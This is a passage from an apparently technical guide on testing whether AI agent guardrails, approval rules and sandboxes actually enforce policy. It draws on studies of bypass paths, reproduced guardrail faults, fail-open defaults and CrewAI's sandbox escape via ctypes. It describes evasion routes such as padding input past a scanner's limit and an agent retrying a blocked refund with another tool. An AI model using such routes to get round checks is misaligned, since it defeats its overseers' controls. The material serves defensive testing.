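2. The front-desk agent hands the conversation to the returns agent. No tool guardrail examines the hand-over.
3. The returns agent takes over. Its own input guardrails don't run, because it is not the first agent.
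4. The returns agent requests a $340 refund. The framework looks for an approval setting on the tool it requested.
5. The returns agent writes the reply, and only its output guardrails run.

Claim A depends on step 4. OpenAI applies approval settings throughout a run, including after a hand-over and inside an agent that another agent uses as a tool, so the hand-over does not by itself remove approval. If the returns agent calls the same `issue_refund` function with its approval rule, the run pauses for a manager's approval.

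The framework skips the approval step if the team that built the returns agent wrote its own `refund_order` function without an approval setting. It finds no rule at step 4 and issues the refund. It also skips the step if the shop put its $200 rule in an input guardrail on the returns agent. That guardrail would work when the returns agent is tested alone, but not when the front desk handles the request first.

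A subtler version of the mistake occurs when the front-desk agent uses the returns agent as a tool. The shop can require approval for that tool, but the manager would then approve only the consultation with the returns agent, perhaps before anyone knows the refund amount. The refund function inside the returns agent needs its own approval rule. The approval request then appears in the outer run, where the shop's application can pass it to the manager.

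The rule therefore belongs on the function that moves the money, and both agents should use that same function. The SDK's `needsApproval` option accepts code that reads the tool's arguments and returns true or false, so the rule can pause only refunds above $200. If the shop worded claim A to cover the total refunded on an order, the code would look up earlier refunds and add them to the new amount. The second of the two $170 refunds would then trigger a review.

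An application can undo this if, when a manager approves a request, it offers the option to keep approving that tool for the rest of the run. OpenAI's framework remembers that choice even if the application saves the run and resumes it later. A manager who approves a $210 refund this way has also approved a $900 refund that the agent requests ten minutes later in the same run. The shop shouldn't offer that option for refunds.

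PraisonAI, another agent framework, handles hand-overs differently. By default, the receiving agent gets only the tools it shares with the agent that handed over, according to PraisonAI's *handoff tool policy*. A front-desk agent without a refund tool could not obtain a refund by handing over. But the returns agent could not issue legitimate refunds after that hand-over either, so the shop would have to give both agents the refund tool or switch the restriction off. Either way, it would need the approval rule.

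### Comparing a guardrail's log with the kernel's records

A list that the developers write themselves can omit a route nobody thought of. The guardrail's log won't reveal the omission, because it contains only what reached the guardrail. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, compared such logs with records from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles programs' requests to open files, start other programs or use the network. Their measurement tool, guardscope, classifies each action in one of three ways:

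- **Checked:** the action crossed an enforcement point.
- **Bypassed:** the action crossed no enforcement point, and nothing else stopped it.
- **Prevented:** a mechanism outside the policy, such as a network block, stopped the action.

"Checked" includes actions that the control allowed, and says nothing about whether it was right to allow them.

The tool, guardscope, first examines a control's source code to predict what it can check. It then runs a fixed workload of 15 actions with no model involved, so that every run contains the same actions. Before each measurement, the control must refuse one forbidden action and record the refusal, because a control that had not finished starting would appear to have gaps. A sensor named Tracee records kernel activity throughout. When a control reports a refusal, guardscope confirms it only if Tracee recorded no trace of the action in the kernel.

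Toyoda and colleagues ran the workload in eight setups, one with no control and the others with a control in different places. The main runs used an agent framework named Pi. Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls, and the other eight wrote files, started programs, read credentials or connected directly to the network.

| Placement | Result for the 15 actions |
|---|---|
| 0. No control | None checked |
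| 1. Gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP, the web's standard protocol | Only the HTTP tool calls checked |
| 2. The same gateway, with direct network access blocked | HTTP tool calls checked, 2 network actions prevented |
| 3. As 2, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 7 checked, 2 prevented, 6 bypassed |
| 4. The framework's own permissions | 7 checked, 8 bypassed |
| 5. Framework permissions and a gateway | 7 checked, 8 bypassed |
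| 6. Policy engine inside the framework's process | 7 checked, 8 bypassed |
| 7. Control in the kernel | 7 checked, 8 bypassed |

Placement 5 shows most clearly that two layers are not necessarily safer than one. The framework's permissions checked all seven tool calls, and the gateway examined only those sent over HTTP, so the gateway gave the company more information about some of those calls but covered none of the other eight actions. Only six actions bypassed placement 3, because it also blocked two network actions that neither layer in placement 5 blocked.

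The kernel control, ActPlane, also checked seven actions, none of which framework permissions checked. It missed every tool call and one network action. By these counts, the two together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining layers this way but did not test the combination.

### The 15 paths

Separately from the 15 test actions, Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, and worked out which placements should check each one. The gateway column below covers placement 3, the most complete gateway, and the framework column covers placements 4 to 6. "Depends" means the result varies with how the developer connected the parts.

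| Path | Gateway | Framework | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A tool changes only the program's memory | Bypassed | Checked | Bypassed |
| 2. A tool's code opens a file or connection itself | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| 3. The framework starts another program | Bypassed | Checked | Checked |
| 4. Code connects directly to the network | Prevented | Bypassed | Checked |
| 5. Code contacts a local go-between, such as a database | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
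| 6. Call to a tool server over HTTP | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| 7. Call to a local tool server through its standard input and output | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| 8. Call to a local tool server by another channel | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| 9. A tool calls a tool server itself | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
| 10. The agent delegates to another agent | Depends | Depends | Checked |
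| 11. The agent gives a task to a scheduler | Bypassed | Bypassed | Depends |
| 12. A program keeps running after the tool call ends | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| 13. The framework acts on the model's text without a tool call | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
| 14. A request other than a tool call on a tool connection | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
| 15. A tool server sends a request back to the framework | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |

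Five paths (2, 5, 11, 12 and 15) bypass every guardrail placed outside the kernel, so adding more gateways or framework checks would not cover them. On path 2, for example, the framework can check the call to the shop's `close_complaint` tool, but not the connection that the tool's code then opens to the payment service. Similarly, a check on the request to schedule a task does not run again when the task later starts.

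The nearly complete coverage in the kernel column is what a control in that position could observe. An actual product observes only the events its developers chose to monitor. Toyoda and colleagues write that their runs confirmed the predictions under every placement, but this overstates the kernel result. The table lists tool calls as checked at the kernel, yet ActPlane checked none of the seven. ActPlane was also hard to install, loading on only one of the three Linux kernel versions they tried.

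Kernel records also contain little information about what an action means. They can show that a program connected to the payment service, but they do not include message content, so a $340 refund looks the same as a $5 one. A kernel control could therefore block or report unexpected connections for the shop, but it could not apply the $200 rule.

The workload tested only four of the 15 paths (2, 4, 6 and 7). All the "depends" entries in the table, and most of the others, are based on reasoning about the designs. The experiment tested only one of the five paths that bypass everything outside the kernel, path 2. The list of paths may also be incomplete, because Toyoda and colleagues developed it from existing frameworks in discussion with two AI models.

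Within those limits, the counts were stable. Placement 1 gave identical results on Pi and on a second framework, OpenClaw, and placements 0 to 3 and 5 gave identical results on two types of processor. The fixed workload makes these comparisons fair, but it doesn't show how often a working agent takes the unchecked paths or how a control performs against an attacker. The tests didn't include the OpenAI Agents SDK or LangChain, so the shop can use the method and the list of paths but has to produce its own results.

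### The shop's coverage map

The shop can mark its own routes in the same terms.

| Route | Claim | Result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent calls `issue_refund`, which has the amount rule | A | Checked | None needed |
| The returns agent calls `refund_order` | A | Bypassed | Replace it with `issue_refund` |
| An agent uses the payment company's hosted refund tool | A | Bypassed by default | Require approval or exclude the tool |
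| `close_complaint` pays compensation | A | Bypassed | Remove the payment, so that the agent must request `issue_refund` |
| The hosted command line contacts the payment service | A | Prevented, if network rules exclude that service | Keep a list of permitted addresses |
| The nightly script pays refunds | A | Bypassed | Enforce the rule outside the framework |
| An agent replies in chat, without streaming | B | Checked, if both agents have the output guardrail | Attach it to both |
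| An agent streams its reply | B | Checked too late | Hold the text until the check passes |
| An agent sends an email through a tool | B | Bypassed | Attach a tool guardrail |

An approval rule on `close_complaint` would not be enough, because the rule checks only the arguments in the request and the tool calculates the compensation after it starts. The nightly script doesn't use the framework, so no framework setting can cover it.

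These marks are predictions until the shop tests the routes. For claim A, it can request a $201 refund by each route, using a test account at the payment company. According to OpenAI, the OpenAI Agents SDK records model calls, tool calls, handoffs and guardrails by default, so the shop can check that record for the approval request. For claim B, it can send itself a made-up customer's address by chat and by email, then check the record for the output or tool guardrail.

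Like a guardrail's log, the framework's record omits whatever happens outside the framework. For refunds, the shop can use the payment company's ledger the way guardscope used the kernel. It checks every refund above $200 from the past month for a matching approval by a manager. A refund without one went out by an unchecked route, which may be one that the shop forgot to list.

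## Testing that a detected violation is actually blocked

Liao reproduced a fault in NeMo Guardrails in which a match didn't lead to a block. The detector involved searches text for patterns the developer has chosen, such as anything shaped like an email address. According to NVIDIA's *Regular Expression Detection Integration*, a match in a reply should make the system discard the reply and tell the user that it can't respond. A later revision added missing code, and the framework then blocked the text it had previously let through.

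The missing piece was an output mapping, which translates a detector's result into "block" or "allow". Detectors need one because their results come in different forms. The pattern detector, documented in NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.regex.actions*, returns a record containing the text, the patterns that matched, and a true-or-false field named `is_match`. For detectors without a mapping, NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.actions.output_mapping* describes a fallback rule:

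- If the result is true or false, true means "allow".
- If the result is a number, anything below 0.5 means "block".
- If the result is anything else, the framework allows the text.

A record falls under the last line, so the framework would allow the text whatever `is_match` contained. Liao doesn't mention the fallback rule, but it would explain both the fault and why it was easy to overlook. If the detector had returned a plain "true" for each match, the fallback would have let every match through and blocked every clean reply, and customers would soon have complained that the agent wasn't answering. Because the detector returned a record instead, the framework sent clean replies as usual, along with the forbidden ones.

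NVIDIA has since removed the fallback. According to its *Release Notes*, NeMo's built-in checks have returned an explicit "allow", "block" or "transform" since version 0.24.0, and code that still supplies a mapping fails with an error. However, a check only returns the decision. NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes* explains that a separate script, called a flow, can read the decision and stop the reply. A developer who writes such a flow but forgets to make it stop the reply can recreate the original fault.

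The same release fixed related problems in NeMo's newer engine. If an output check on a streamed reply fails to run, the engine now stops the reply. If the engine can't read a content-safety model's answer, it now reports an error instead of treating the check as passed.

### How Liao confirmed the cases

Liao looked for such faults in the public repair histories of open-source projects. Each repair provides two revisions to compare: the parent, which is the revision just before the repair, and the repaired one. Liao put a harmless marker through both and counted a case only if it met six conditions:

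1. Both revisions were identifiable.
2. There was evidence that the framework was meant to check this data.
3. The marker appeared only in the part of the system that the repair changed.
4. The guardrail's code ran in the parent.
5. The parent missed the marker, or detected it and failed to act.
6. The repaired revision corrected that same failure.

The second condition excludes changes that only add a feature. As evidence of intent, Liao relied mainly on an existing test in eight cases, the developers' own discussion in five, settings or documentation in four, and the framework's treatment of equivalent data in one. The fourth condition excludes guardrails that never ran. Liao also excluded parents that failed closed, because they had not lost protection.

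Liao labelled 195 pull requests (proposed code changes) and issue reports by hand, and also checked leads from other sources such as commit histories. Of the 18 confirmed cases, four are in LiteLLM and three are in Promptfoo, a tool for testing language-model applications. NeMo Guardrails and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel have two each, and seven other projects have one each. The four LiteLLM cases affected different parts of the library, so they were separate mistakes. Twelve cases are in Python code and six in other languages.

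The 14 cases that affected an action fall into three groups:

- **Content got through (5 cases).** The parent released text that the repaired revision blocks, filters or rewrites. The NeMo pattern detector is one example.
- **A stop didn't happen (3 cases).** A tool ran, or a request continued, past a point where the developer had told the system to pause. Liao's example is Haystack, a framework from the company deepset.
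- **A rule had no effect (6 cases).** A check, a limit or a rule update was in place but never took effect. Liao's example is CrewAI.

The Haystack case probably involved breakpoints, which deepset introduced in *Haystack 2.16.0* mainly as a debugging aid. A shop that used a breakpoint to hold refunds for a manager would be relying on it for something more serious than debugging.

In seven of the 14 cases, Liao observed the framework's own action, such as a block. In six, Liao observed an enforcement setting, and in one, Liao used an artificial stand-in for the component that would have acted. The other four cases are less direct. In three, information failed to reach a safety prompt or a program that evaluates results, and in one, Microsoft's AutoGen hid information from a monitoring record.

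CrewAI's maintainers have since published a fix for what looks like a similar fault. The notes for version 1.15.19 include the line "Run model call hooks on every path and propagate a deny". A hook is the developer's own code that the framework runs at a set point, such as before a model call. The line implies that the framework never ran the developer's check on some paths, and that a refusal by the check didn't always take effect. CrewAI (2026) dates version 1.15.17 to 19 August, so the fix in 1.15.19 is recent, but the notes don't list the affected releases. The fix may or may not be the repair in Liao's collection.

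### Four families of fault

Liao sorts the cases into families by the first connection that broke between the data and the decision. A case's family determines where a test has to put its marker.

| Family | Cases | What went wrong | Where the marker goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | 5 | The data was in a field that the check didn't read | Only in that field |
| Adapter | 5 | The framework didn't turn the result into an action | Where the detector is sure to flag it |
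| Authority | 4 | Two channels described one event, and the check read the wrong one | In the channel that counts, with harmless content in the other |
| Surface | 4 | A new kind of input or stream was outside the check | Only in the new kind |

The carrier example comes from Invariant, which compares an agent's actions with written policies. Its analyser correctly matched a forbidden tool call nested inside a message. But the framework had put the "pending" label, which marks actions that haven't run yet, only on the outer message. The system therefore treated the nested call as not pending and discarded the violation. The shop could have the same problem if an update moved the refund amount from `amount` to `payment.amount`. An approval rule that treats a missing amount as zero would then let a $340 refund through.

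NeMo's pattern detector belongs to the adapter family. Another NeMo fix, which Liao doesn't discuss, looks similar. GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails* (2026), a copy of the project's release notes, lists a November 2025 fix that ensures a "stop flag" is set when parallel checks find a violation. The entry is a single line, but it suggests that those checks could previously find a violation without stopping the request.

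Authority faults occur when a framework keeps two descriptions of the same event. For example, a model's output may contain both the text "I'll refund your $20 delivery fee" and a structured tool call to `issue_refund` with the amount 340. The framework executes the tool call, so a check that reads the text approves the wrong amount. Liao also describes frameworks that replace the agent a developer named with an internal copy. A rule written for the named agent may then fail to match the copy.

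Surface faults appear when a framework starts to support a new kind of input or output. For example, a guardrail may read customers' text from a field named `messages`, while a newer request format puts the text in `input`. The guardrail still runs, but it checks an empty or outdated field. Images and streamed replies can cause the same problem. One of Liao's cases, a fix to LangChain's redaction of streamed text, fits this category. The fix may be the change in version 1.3.2 that extended LangChain's personal-data check to streamed replies.

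In all four families the guardrail's code runs, unlike in a bypass, although the customer or the payment company sees the same result.

### The parts of a canary test

Liao's method for confirming a fault also works as a test that a company can run on its own system. A canary test sends a harmless marker that the guardrail must block, and checks both that the guardrail saw it and that the system blocked it. Liao calls the written specification a "canary contract", and it has five parts:

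1. **Version pair.** The two revisions to compare. Everything else stays the same, so that a difference in the result comes from the code.
2. **Boundary.** The guardrail that should stop the marker, and the reason for expecting it to.
3. **Placement.** The one place where the marker appears. If it also appears somewhere else, another check may catch it and hide the fault.
4. **Visibility check.** Whether the guardrail saw and recognised the marker.
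5. **Decision check.** Whether the system then took the right action, such as blocking a reply or pausing a refund.

The marker can be very simple. Liao used items such as a forbidden tool name, a fake password and a word that matched a pattern. The guardrail should recognise the marker easily, so that a failure points to the connection between the parts rather than to the detector.

### A canary test for claim B

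Suppose the shop supports claim B with LangChain's personal-data check and its own detector, and streams replies in its web chat. The marker is `canary-7f3@example.com`, an address that belongs to no real customer.

The shop runs the test on LangChain 1.3.1 and 1.3.2. The check began covering streamed replies in 1.3.2, so the test should fail on 1.3.1 and pass on 1.3.2. If it passes on both, the test probably isn't using the streamed route.

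The shop has turned on output checking and set it to block violations. Its detector flags any email address that is not in the current customer's record. The shop records these settings in the test so that later readers know why the marker should be blocked.

The marker must appear only in the streamed reply. If the customer's message, the system prompt or the order record contained it, an input check or a tool check could stop it there. A real model might also refuse to write the address or word the reply differently each time, so the shop replaces it with a fake model, a small program that always returns the same text. The program sends "You can also write to canary-7f" and then "3@example.com", so that neither piece contains the whole address. Developers routinely build fake models like this. According to GitPedia, NVIDIA added a streaming one to NeMo's performance tests in January 2026.

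For the visibility check, the shop can make the detector record every match, because it wrote the detector. After the run, that record must contain the marker and the number of the test conversation.

**Decision check.** A test program replaces the customer's browser and saves all the text it receives. The test fails if the marker or its first half appears in that text. Checking only the finished reply in the shop's database could miss a leak, because the system could remove the address from the stored copy after the customer has seen it.

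The two checks together have four possible results.

| Detector flagged the marker | Marker reached the test browser | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The test passes, if the controls below also pass |
| Yes | Yes | The block is missing or comes too late |
| No | Yes | The marker never reached the detector, or the detector didn't recognise it |
| No | No | Something else stopped the marker, so the test has to be repeated |

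The last row can look like a pass even if the guardrail did nothing, because a fake model that didn't start or a dropped connection can produce the same result. On version 1.3.1, the shop may well get the result in the second row if the output check examines the finished reply after the customer has received it piece by piece.

Two extra runs serve as controls. In one, the fake model sends the same marker in a non-streamed reply. Both versions should block it, which would show that the detector recognises the address and that any difference comes from streaming. In the other, the fake model streams the test customer's own email address, which should get through. Without that run, a system that blocked every streamed reply would pass the test.

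The test would need small changes for NVIDIA's checks. When they block part of a streamed reply, NVIDIA's software sends a response in JSON, a standard format for structured data, which the shop's chat page has to recognise. The shop should run the test at least once with its real page, since a test program can't reveal a fault in the page's code. Redaction needs its own test, because NVIDIA's software applies a check's rewrites only to replies that aren't streamed. A shop that chose to remove addresses from replies could therefore pass the test with an unstreamed reply and fail it with a streamed one.

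### Why other tests miss these faults

Testers often use jailbreak prompts, which are messages worded to make a model break its rules. These prompts help measure how well a model or detector withstands an attacker, but a system can pass such tests even if detecting a violation doesn't trigger the block. The model may refuse, leaving no violation for the guardrail to stop. A prompt may also put the same text in every field. Liao points out that both the faulty and repaired versions can then pass, because the guardrail still reads one of the old fields. For the shop, a jailbreak prompt containing a stranger's address would test the input check before it tested anything about the reply.

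NeMo's pattern detector would have passed tests of detection alone. Liao compared the full canary test with partial ones on five cases, from Invariant, NeMo, CrewAI, Haystack and LangChain. All five passed ordinary tests of whether the application worked. Checking only whether the guardrail saw the marker missed the NeMo and Haystack faults. Five chosen cases show that partial tests can miss real faults, but not how often they do.

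Some products include a way to test a guardrail separately from the live system. For example, Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* has administrators send the sentence "My name is John Smith" to an address that only runs checks. The response contains the status "blocked" and the name of the check responsible. This confirms both the detection and the guardrail's verdict, but it doesn't test the live system's chat page, its streaming or the code that connects them to the guardrail. According to NVIDIA, before version 0.24.0 NeMo's checking address could return a pass when the requested checks couldn't run on the message. It now returns an error.

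Logs can also be misleading. According to CrewAI's *Tool Hooks*, a blocked tool doesn't run, but hooks set to run after the tool call still do. If the shop used such a hook to log "refund completed", the log would contain refunds that never happened. A hook that runs before the call could log "refund blocked" even if the framework ignores the refusal and the refund goes through. The decision check in a canary test of claim A should therefore read the ledger of a test account at the payment company. The test should also keep watching after the first block, because CrewAI reports the block to the agent and continues the run, and the agent may then try to pay the customer with a different tool.

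### How far the evidence goes

The 18 cases show that a guardrail can be configured and running and still let violations through. Each case has a repeatable test that fails on one revision and passes on the next, which is much stronger evidence than a bug report. The cases come from 11 projects and several programming languages, so the problem isn't limited to one team's code.

A collection chosen for reproducibility can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, but two smaller checks in the study give a rough idea. In one, Liao examined a random sample of 55 merged pull requests (changes the maintainers had accepted) and confirmed no cases. That rules out very high rates but not moderate ones. If 5% of merged changes repaired such a fault, a sample of this size would contain none about 6% of the time, and if 1% did, about 58% of the time.

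For the other check, Liao set the rules in advance and then reviewed 300 recently closed pull requests, of which maintainers had merged 186. A search for relevant terms found 27. Liao excluded 23 of those, confirmed one new case and was still trying to reproduce the other three, so the total could rise to four. The search would also have missed any repair that its developers described in other words. Both checks count repairs, so they leave out faults that nobody has found yet. An organization can't use these counts to estimate the chance that its own release has such a fault.

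The study is even weaker evidence that updates remove protections. To show a removal, Liao would need three revisions: an early one that blocks the marker, a later one that lets it through, and a repaired one that blocks it again. None of the 18 cases has the early revision. In nine cases the guardrail was already supposed to cover the affected data, but that doesn't prove it ever did. NeMo's pattern detector may never have blocked anything before the repair. An earlier edition of NVIDIA's *Release Notes* lists the detector as new in what appears to be the release GitPedia dates to March 2026, and the mapping could have been missing from the start.

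Eight other cases come closer to an update that weakens a safety claim. In those, the framework added support for a new form of data that the existing guardrail didn't cover. The updates removed no existing protection, so a shop that didn't use the new feature would have been unaffected. But a shop that turned on streaming after such an update would have had a gap in claim B without changing any guardrail setting. Liao classifies the remaining case separately because the evidence doesn't support putting it in either group.

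In all 18 comparisons, the newer revision was safer. A shop that had stayed on the parent revision would have kept the fault, so these cases are no reason to assume that an old version is safe because it hasn't changed. The shop can look for an earlier revision without the fault by running its canary test on older releases as well as at each update. If the marker is blocked in January's release, gets through in March's and is blocked again in May's, the shop has found a protection that an update removed.

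## Confirming that the guardrail is switched on and stays on

A canary test gives evidence only about the system the shop tested, on the day it ran the test. A week later, the guardrail may not be running on the live servers, even if nobody has edited its settings. A protection can disappear without a crash, error or warning, which is called a silent failure.

### Settings that have no effect

Of the 409 fixed framework bugs that Zhang and colleagues examined, 14 (3.4%) fell into the category "User Configuration Ignored", in which the framework disregarded a setting and carried on as normal. Five were in LangChain or LangGraph, four in CrewAI, three in AutoGen and two in SmolAgents. In one example, a LangChain user set `num_gpu=4` to run a component on the graphics processor, but it ran entirely on the ordinary processor. That user could notice that the component was slow. If a framework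 ignored the setting for the shop's output check, replies would arrive at the usual speed and look normal.

Ten of the 409 bugs came from a related mistake, in which an optional setting never reached the code that needed it. Zhang and colleagues note that such mistakes rarely produce an error message. Sometimes an unrelated problem exposes them. One CrewAI user had chosen models from a company other than OpenAI, but found out from an authentication error that CrewAI's planning feature was calling OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini anyway. With a valid OpenAI key, the call would probably have succeeded, and a model the user hadn't chosen would have done the planning.

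The 3.4% is a share of reported and fixed bugs, not the chance that a framework will ignore a particular setting. It probably understates how common ignored settings are relative to other bugs. Users can hardly miss crashes and error messages, which made up 54% of the collection, but they can report an ignored setting only if they notice that it did nothing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their data omits unreported silent failures. They don't say how many of the 14 bugs affected a guardrail.

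Framework developers' own tests offer limited protection. Zhang and colleagues argue that the usual automated methods, such as feeding a program random inputs, cannot show whether a setting took effect. Developers included a test with 181 of the 409 fixes, or about half of the fixes outside documentation. The other fixes came with no test to catch the same mistake if it returned. Of the 273 bugs whose triggers the researchers could analyse, 251 involved a particular configuration, such as the choice of model or tool. The shop should therefore test its guardrail with exactly the settings it uses in production.

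### Checks that run only on request

Even when a framework obeys every setting, the settings may not do what the developer expects. Fiddler, a guardrail vendor, offers a service that searches text for personal data and for secrets such as passwords. A company can connect it to LiteLLM, which can run as a gateway between an agent and its model. According to Fiddler's *LiteLLM Guardrails*, the gateway checks every request if a setting named `default_on` is true, but only the requests that name the guardrail if it is false.

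Suppose the shop's chat service names the guardrail in each request. Later, another developer writes an email service that uses the same gateway but doesn't name the guardrail. Both services work, and the gateway's configuration file still lists the guardrail, but nothing checks the emails. Fiddler recommends setting `default_on` to true, so that developers don't have to remember to name the guardrail in each request.

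Changing one check can also disable another. By default, the service looks for both personal data and secrets, but once a developer lists either check in the settings, only explicitly enabled checks run. A developer who adds an entry only for secrets, perhaps to block them instead of redacting them, therefore turns off the personal-data check that claim B depends on. Fiddler warns about this and advises developers to list both checks.

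Fiddler's sample configuration enables both checks for every request but runs them only before the model call. Claim B concerns the model's replies, so a shop that copied the sample would have a working guardrail that never checked them. The shop would need to add the `post_call` mode, which checks the model's output, and choose blocking instead of the default, redaction.

### Errors that look like a pass

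A guardrail can itself fail. According to the *Quickstart* for OpenAI's separate guardrail library, if a check cannot run, for example because the settings name a model that doesn't exist, the library continues by default and returns `tripwire_triggered=False`. It returns the same value for harmless text, so a misspelt model name could disable a check on every request while the results showed only passes.

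OpenAI calls this default "Fail-Safe Mode". The name is confusing because Saltzer and Schroeder used "fail-safe defaults" for nearly the opposite behaviour. To stop the run when a check fails, the developer must set `raise_guardrail_errors=True`, which OpenAI calls "Fail-Secure Mode".

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted service for OpenAI's models, has a content filter for categories such as hate and violence. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or takes too long, the request still completes without filtering. The service returns HTTP 200, the standard code for success, and the only sign of the failure is an error object in the `content_filter_results` field with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for that object. An application that reads only the text of the reply will show customers unfiltered replies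 without recording the failure.

The name of the field can also vary. An October 2024 edition of Microsoft's *Content filtering* page showed the error in `content_filter_result` rather than `content_filter_results`. The shop should check both names, since a monitor that checks only one could miss the error.

### The CrewAI sandbox fallback

CrewAI's Code Interpreter Tool let an agent run Python code written by a model. CrewAI intended the code to run in a Docker container, a common type of sandbox. *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026), a security notice from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, reports that when Docker was unavailable, the tool ran the code in SandboxPython, a weaker sandbox that forbids certain Python modules. It did not forbid `ctypes`, which lets Python code call functions written in C, so an attacker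 who could influence the agent, for instance through hostile text in a document, could use it to escape from the sandbox.

The switch could also happen partway through a run. According to CrewAI, the tool checked for Docker before each code execution. If Docker stopped between two executions, the first would run in the container and the second in the weaker sandbox. A test at startup would have passed because Docker was still running then.

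CrewAI replied that its documentation described the fallback, and that users who needed strict isolation should make sure Docker was available. It conceded that users might expect isolation throughout their deployment, and that the "silent fallback" could run code with less isolation than they expected. It planned to add `ctypes` to the forbidden list, and was considering clearer warnings, better documentation and an option to fail closed, which would refuse to run the code without Docker.

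The documentation defence is partly right, since a developer who had read the documentation could have monitored Docker. But documentation only describes what a tool may do, and a developer also needs to know which sandbox ran a particular piece of code. If a company claimed "our agent's code always runs in a container", that claim was false whenever the agent ran code while Docker was stopped, regardless of what was documented.

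CrewAI eventually removed the tool altogether:

- **15 March 2026.** A pre-release, version 1.11.0rc1, included a fix that CrewAI described as "Resolve code interpreter sandbox escape issue".
- **30 March.** CERT Coordination Center published its notice and said that no complete patch was available for all the flaws. It advised users to remove or restrict the tool where possible, and to monitor Docker.
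- **7 April.** Version 1.14.0 removed the tool and deprecated the settings for running code, according to CrewAI's *Changelog*.
- **25 April.** Version 1.14.3 added tools for two external sandbox services, Daytona and E2B.
- **20 May.** CrewAI told CERT Coordination Center that it had completely removed the tool, including the fallback, and that current releases fixed all the reported flaws.

Removing the tool solved the problem more thoroughly than a fail-closed option, because it left no fallback for a developer to configure wrongly. But CrewAI listed the removal under "Refactoring", a heading for changes to code's internal structure, so someone who read only the list of bug fixes would have missed it. CrewAI's overview examples still included the tool until a release on 4 September.

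A company that runs its own code tool can guard against a similar switch by checking the sandbox before every execution. For example, it can put a file with a secret label inside the container and have the launching program read the label first, refusing to run the code if the label is missing.

### Failing open or failing closed

When a guardrail cannot run, it fails open if the system lets the action proceed and fails closed if the system stops it. The shop can estimate the cost of each choice.

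Suppose a checker is unavailable 0.1% of the time and the shop handles 200,000 requests a day, so about 200 requests a day arrive while the checker is down. If the guardrail fails open, the system answers those requests without screening them. If one request in 1,000 would lead to a violation, this lets through about one violation every five days. If the guardrail fails closed, the system refuses all of the roughly 200 daily requests, nearly all of them legitimate. Failing open may be the better choice when the harm is minor, such as an impolite reply, but probably not when the reply contains someone's medical history.

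The daily average can mislead because outages often come all at once. Over a 30-day month, 0.1% downtime is about 43 minutes. If all of it falls on a single afternoon, about 6,000 consecutive requests go unscreened or unanswered.

The estimate also assumes that the checker fails at random, but an attacker may be able to make it fail. By default, Fiddler's service scans up to 50,000 characters per request, and in its fail-open setting it skips any ordinary message text beyond that limit. An attacker could therefore evade the checker in every request, despite its 99.9% availability, by putting 50,000 harmless characters before the malicious text.

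The products discussed so far differ in their defaults.

| Product | Problem | Default result | How to fail closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's guardrail library | A check cannot run | The run continues and the result shows no violation | Set `raise_guardrail_errors=True` |
| Azure OpenAI | The filter is down or too slow | The service returns an unfiltered reply | Have the application look for the error and withhold the reply |
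| Fiddler with LiteLLM | The gateway cannot reach Fiddler | The gateway blocks the request | Keep the default |
| Fiddler with LiteLLM | A detector inside Fiddler's service fails | The request proceeds | Set `failure_mode: closed` |
| CrewAI's former code tool | Docker is unavailable | The code runs in a weaker sandbox | No option before CrewAI removed the tool |

Fiddler needs two settings because LiteLLM can detect when the service is unreachable, but not when a detector inside it has timed out, because the service still returns HTTP 200. Fiddler states that no request can bypass scanning if both settings are set to fail closed. That is true only of requests that pass through the gateway with the guardrail turned on. Even then, the service scans only message text and the arguments of tool calls, so it would miss an address in an image.

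A system can fail closed without showing the customer an error page. For claim A, the shop can put every refund in the manager's queue when the amount rule cannot run, so customers with small refunds wait longer but still get their money. For claim B, the application can replace the reply with a fixed sentence promising an email from a colleague. These alternatives matter because a check that turns away many customers creates pressure to switch it off, and someone who does so during a busy afternoon may forget to switch it back on.

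### Silent failures in one production system

There is little evidence about how long such faults last in practice. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents one working system in detail, a personal assistant that connects language models to WhatsApp and Discord and runs about 40 scheduled jobs on a single Mac. By the end of the study, the assistant had 4,286 unit tests (small automated tests of individual pieces of code) and 827 further checks of its rules and settings.

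Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator showed no problem. The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. People reading the assistant's messages discovered about 70% of them, for example because a daily summary looked thin or hadn't arrived.

Several incidents closely resemble the loss of a guardrail:

- **Empty checks.** Of the 827 checks, 67 did nothing for months. The program that ran them looked for their code in one field, but the code was in a field with a different name. The program therefore ran an empty piece of code, which never fails, and recorded a pass each time.
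- **A skipped validation.** An automated tool added a new validation step to eight scripts but left out a line that the step needed. The step crashed in all eight, and a fail-open guard caught the error and skipped the validation.
- **An unread warning.** One component couldn't find a file and switched to an unfiltered mode for five days. It recorded the switch in a log, but nobody read the entry. Clearer warnings of the kind CrewAI considered might have gone unread in the same way.
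- **Errors left out of a summary.** A report counted checks that failed but not checks that crashed, so it announced that all the rules held when some checks hadn't finished.

Wu discovered the 67 empty checks through a practice called sabotage validation. After adding a check, the operator deliberately breaks what it is supposed to protect, confirms that the check reports the problem, and undoes the damage. One new check still passed during the sabotage, and investigating it led to the others. A shop could do the same by turning off output checking on a test server and confirming that its monitoring raises an alarm.

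Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents to see what the automated checks had contributed. The checks had prevented none and given partial warning of two. Wu judged that, after repairs and additions, they would block at least half of any recurrence in 13 of the 15 cases. Wu concludes that such checks stop old failures from returning but don't predict new ones. The lack of prevented incidents is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the collection could include only failures that had got past every automated indicator. The figure of 13 is a judgment by the people who built the checks.

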